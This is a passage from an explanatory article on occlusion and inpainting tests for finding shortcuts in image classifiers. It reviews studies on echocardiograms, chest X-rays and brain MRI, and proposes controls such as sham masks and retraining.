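The small gap in AUC means that the fixed classifier still ranked patients well with the black circle in place. The circle was the same size in every image and could not reveal the label, so the classifier must have learned something useful about the area outside it. That evidence may still be the patient's age rather than damage from glaucoma. Poor results from a fixed model are harder to interpret, because the mask itself may have caused them.

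### Covering the heart in ultrasound images

Madani, Arnaout and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and accurate view classification of echocardiograms using deep learning*, trained a CNN to identify which of 15 standard views of the heart an ultrasound image showed. It was 91.7 per cent accurate on single images. They used occlusion to check whether it relied on border regions or markings instead of the heart, covering parts of the test images with grey masks of different shapes. Accuracy fell significantly only when a mask covered the heart.

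This is good evidence against a classifier that depends on the markings alone. It is weaker evidence that the markings play no role, because the classifier could use one marking in place of another or in place of the heart. Madani and colleagues report only overall accuracy for the masked images, so we cannot tell whether the errors were spread over many views or concentrated in one. They also did not retrain the network, so the grey shape over the heart may have caused some of the errors. Showing the network only the heart would test whether the heart is enough to identify the view.

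### Replacing a region with something realistic

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that used generated content to remove tumours or turn lesions into healthy tissue. This avoids the sharp edges of a mask, but the generated content can itself be evidence for a class.

*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) removed whole objects from everyday photographs. To test a keyboard classifier, it compared versions of each photograph with the keyboard removed and with another object, such as the monitor, removed. The keyboard score should be lowest when the keyboard is missing. In one example, the score was 4.67 without the keyboard and 1.99 with the keyboard but without the monitors, so the classifier had relied more on the monitors than on the keyboard.

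Across all 80 kinds of object, the classifiers broke this rule in 34 per cent of cases. The computer mouse classifier broke it in about 95 per cent, although its average precision was 0.88 out of 1. The rule is strict, because a single removal that lowers the score too far is enough to break it. If scores were random, a classifier would break it half the time on photographs with one other object, and three quarters of the time on those with three others. When Shetty and colleagues instead compared the score without the target to the average score of the other versions, the overall rate was 24 per cent.

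Shetty and colleagues also considered whether the edits themselves could have caused such effects. In a related experiment with networks that label every pixel of a scene, removing a car affected the labelling of roads in 21 per cent of images and of sidewalks in 22 per cent. For most other pairs of objects, removing one had little effect on the labelling of the other, so they argue that general traces of editing cannot be the cause. Traces specific to cars could still be, since the generated surface where a car had stood might look like a sidewalk. Results on unedited photographs support their interpretation, because the network also labelled sidewalks much less accurately in scenes without cars, although those scenes may have been harder for other reasons.

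Adding edited images to the training data reduced the rule-breaking, but classifiers that broke the rule less often did not reliably perform better on real photographs with unusual combinations of objects. The classifiers trained to obey the rule broke it in 25 per cent of cases and had a mean average precision of 0.52 on these photographs, compared with 0.50 without edited images. A simpler version, trained on images with one random object removed, broke the rule in 32 per cent of cases but reached 0.54. When the training photographs all contained at least two objects, the order was reversed.

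### Adding disease to a healthy film

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) added evidence to images instead of removing it. Their image generator takes a normal chest X-ray and a short text prompt and produces a version with the requested disease. They gave the edited X-rays to four existing models that score several diseases at once. Adding a hernia should not make a model much more confident that the lungs contain fluid.

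In all four models, however, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. The effect was especially strong in ElixrB, whose scores for pneumonia and edema typically rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the generator added a different disease. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use any sign of illness as a shortcut for other illnesses.

The generator sometimes added more than the requested disease. Radiologists found an enlarged heart in 92 per cent of films meant to show edema, which often accompanies it, but also in 35 to 50 per cent of films meant to show something else. A higher score for an enlarged heart was therefore correct in many cases. The radiologists judged 93 per cent of the generated films realistic, but they did not rate real films for comparison.

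A more serious gap is the lack of a sham edit, in which the generator would redraw each normal film with a prompt for "no disease". The generator redraws the whole film, which may leave traces that people cannot see. Cooke and colleagues compared films with added disease to untouched originals, so both the disease and the redrawing could have raised the scores. ElixrB and one other model tended to detect edema whatever the generator had added, which would fit either explanation. A sham edit would separate the effect of the disease from that of the redrawing.

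Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on a mixture of real and generated films. It was much less sensitive to unrelated diseases, but it had a new bias in the opposite direction, tending to miss a second disease when one was already present. They attribute this to the generator adding only one disease at a time.

### A fill from an undecided case

*SliceMap* (Jiang, Wu and Qin, 2026) used occlusion to look for regions that distinguish men's and women's brains in MRI scans. Instead of the usual grey, it filled each square of 15 by 15 pixels with the same area from a real scan. This was the scan whose score was closest to zero, meaning that the network was undecided about the person's sex.

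A fill taken from a neutral scan looks like brain tissue, but individual regions of that scan may not be neutral. If one region contributes +3 and another −3, the total is zero, yet pasting the first region into another scan could push the score towards "male". Tissue from two people may also not line up at the edge of the square. Averaging the results from several neutral scans would reduce the influence of any single one.

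The heatmaps highlighted a region near the front of the brain. To check this result, Jiang and colleagues trained new networks on small cubes cut from either this region or a control region with low occlusion scores.

| Region | Accuracy | Correlation between true and predicted sex |
|---|---|---|
| Selected region | 72.9% | 0.457 |
| Control region | 65.0% | 0.304 |

The selected region was more informative, as the heatmaps had suggested. But accuracy on the control region was also well above 54 per cent, the score for always answering "male" on the complete collection, so a low occlusion score did not mean that the region contained no information. A network trained only on the best slice in the front-to-back direction was 80 per cent accurate, although that slice did not pass through the selected region. Much of the information is evidently available outside the selected region. With only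 one control region, it is also hard to say how unusual the selected region is.

### Controls that separate the causes

An occlusion test becomes more informative when researchers combine it with controls:

- Use several fills on exactly the same pixels. Different labels show that the fill matters.
- Apply a sham mask, which covers an equally large area that should not affect the diagnosis. It should also create about as much new edge.
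- Run blank images in several colours through the classifier to look for a default class, although this check can miss one, as with the green-pixel network.
- Give all classes masks of the same shape and size, so that the outline cannot reveal the label.
- Report error rates for each class at the original threshold.
- Retrain on masked images to find out whether the visible part contains enough information.
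- Replace the hidden region with realistic content, and include a sham edit that changes nothing of medical importance.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) supports the use of sham masks. It examines tests that remove pixels in order of importance, and adds random removal as a reference because removing pixels lowers the score both by losing information and by making the image unfamiliar to the classifier. In a test that shows only one region, the mask may cover too much of the film to leave room for a sham of the same size. Drawing only the mask's outline on the complete film would at least test the effect of its edge.

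The table below combines the examples and studies from the preceding sections and is not itself a published result. It is based on the assumptions that a mask leaves one part visible and that the classifier then outputs "normal" more often.

| Cause | Different fills | Sham mask | Retraining | Context from another healthy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-defined target | same labels | little change | errors against the source label remain | labels still match the part labels |
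| Context predicted the label | same tilt whenever the cue is missing | little change if the cue stays visible | tilt shrinks if the part contains evidence | label depends on whether the new context has the cue |
| Part needs a reference region | direction depends on the fill | little change if the reference stays visible | tilt disappears, but the AUC stays lower | errors in both directions |
| Default class | same tilt with any fill that shows no disease | little change if it hides no disease | tilt disappears if the part contains evidence | same tilt as with a plain fill |
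| Mask acts as a signal | tilt varies with the fill or outline | similar tilt | tilt disappears, unless masks differ between classes | tilt mostly disappears |

No single column separates all five causes. For example, a shortcut and a default class both produce the same tilt across many fills. Restoring only the suspected cue can distinguish them. If the letters alone bring back the label "pneumonia", the classifier was using a shortcut.

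Several causes can also act together. Suppose the physician keeps the infected lung and tests four versions of the film, with these invented scores:

| Surroundings of the infected lung | Score |
|---|---|
| Original film | 2.3 |
| Healthy surroundings from another film, with the letters added | 2.0 |
| The same healthy surroundings, without the letters | −0.3 |
| Black mask | −1.2 |

Of the 3.5-point fall in the score, 0.3 comes from changing the other surroundings, 2.3 from removing the letters and 0.9 from replacing the healthy tissue with black. Removing the letters changes the label to "normal". In a network where the effect of one region depends on the others, these amounts depend on the order of the changes, so the physician should also add the letters to the black mask. If this raises the score by about 2.3 points, the estimate of the letters' effect depends little on the surroundings.
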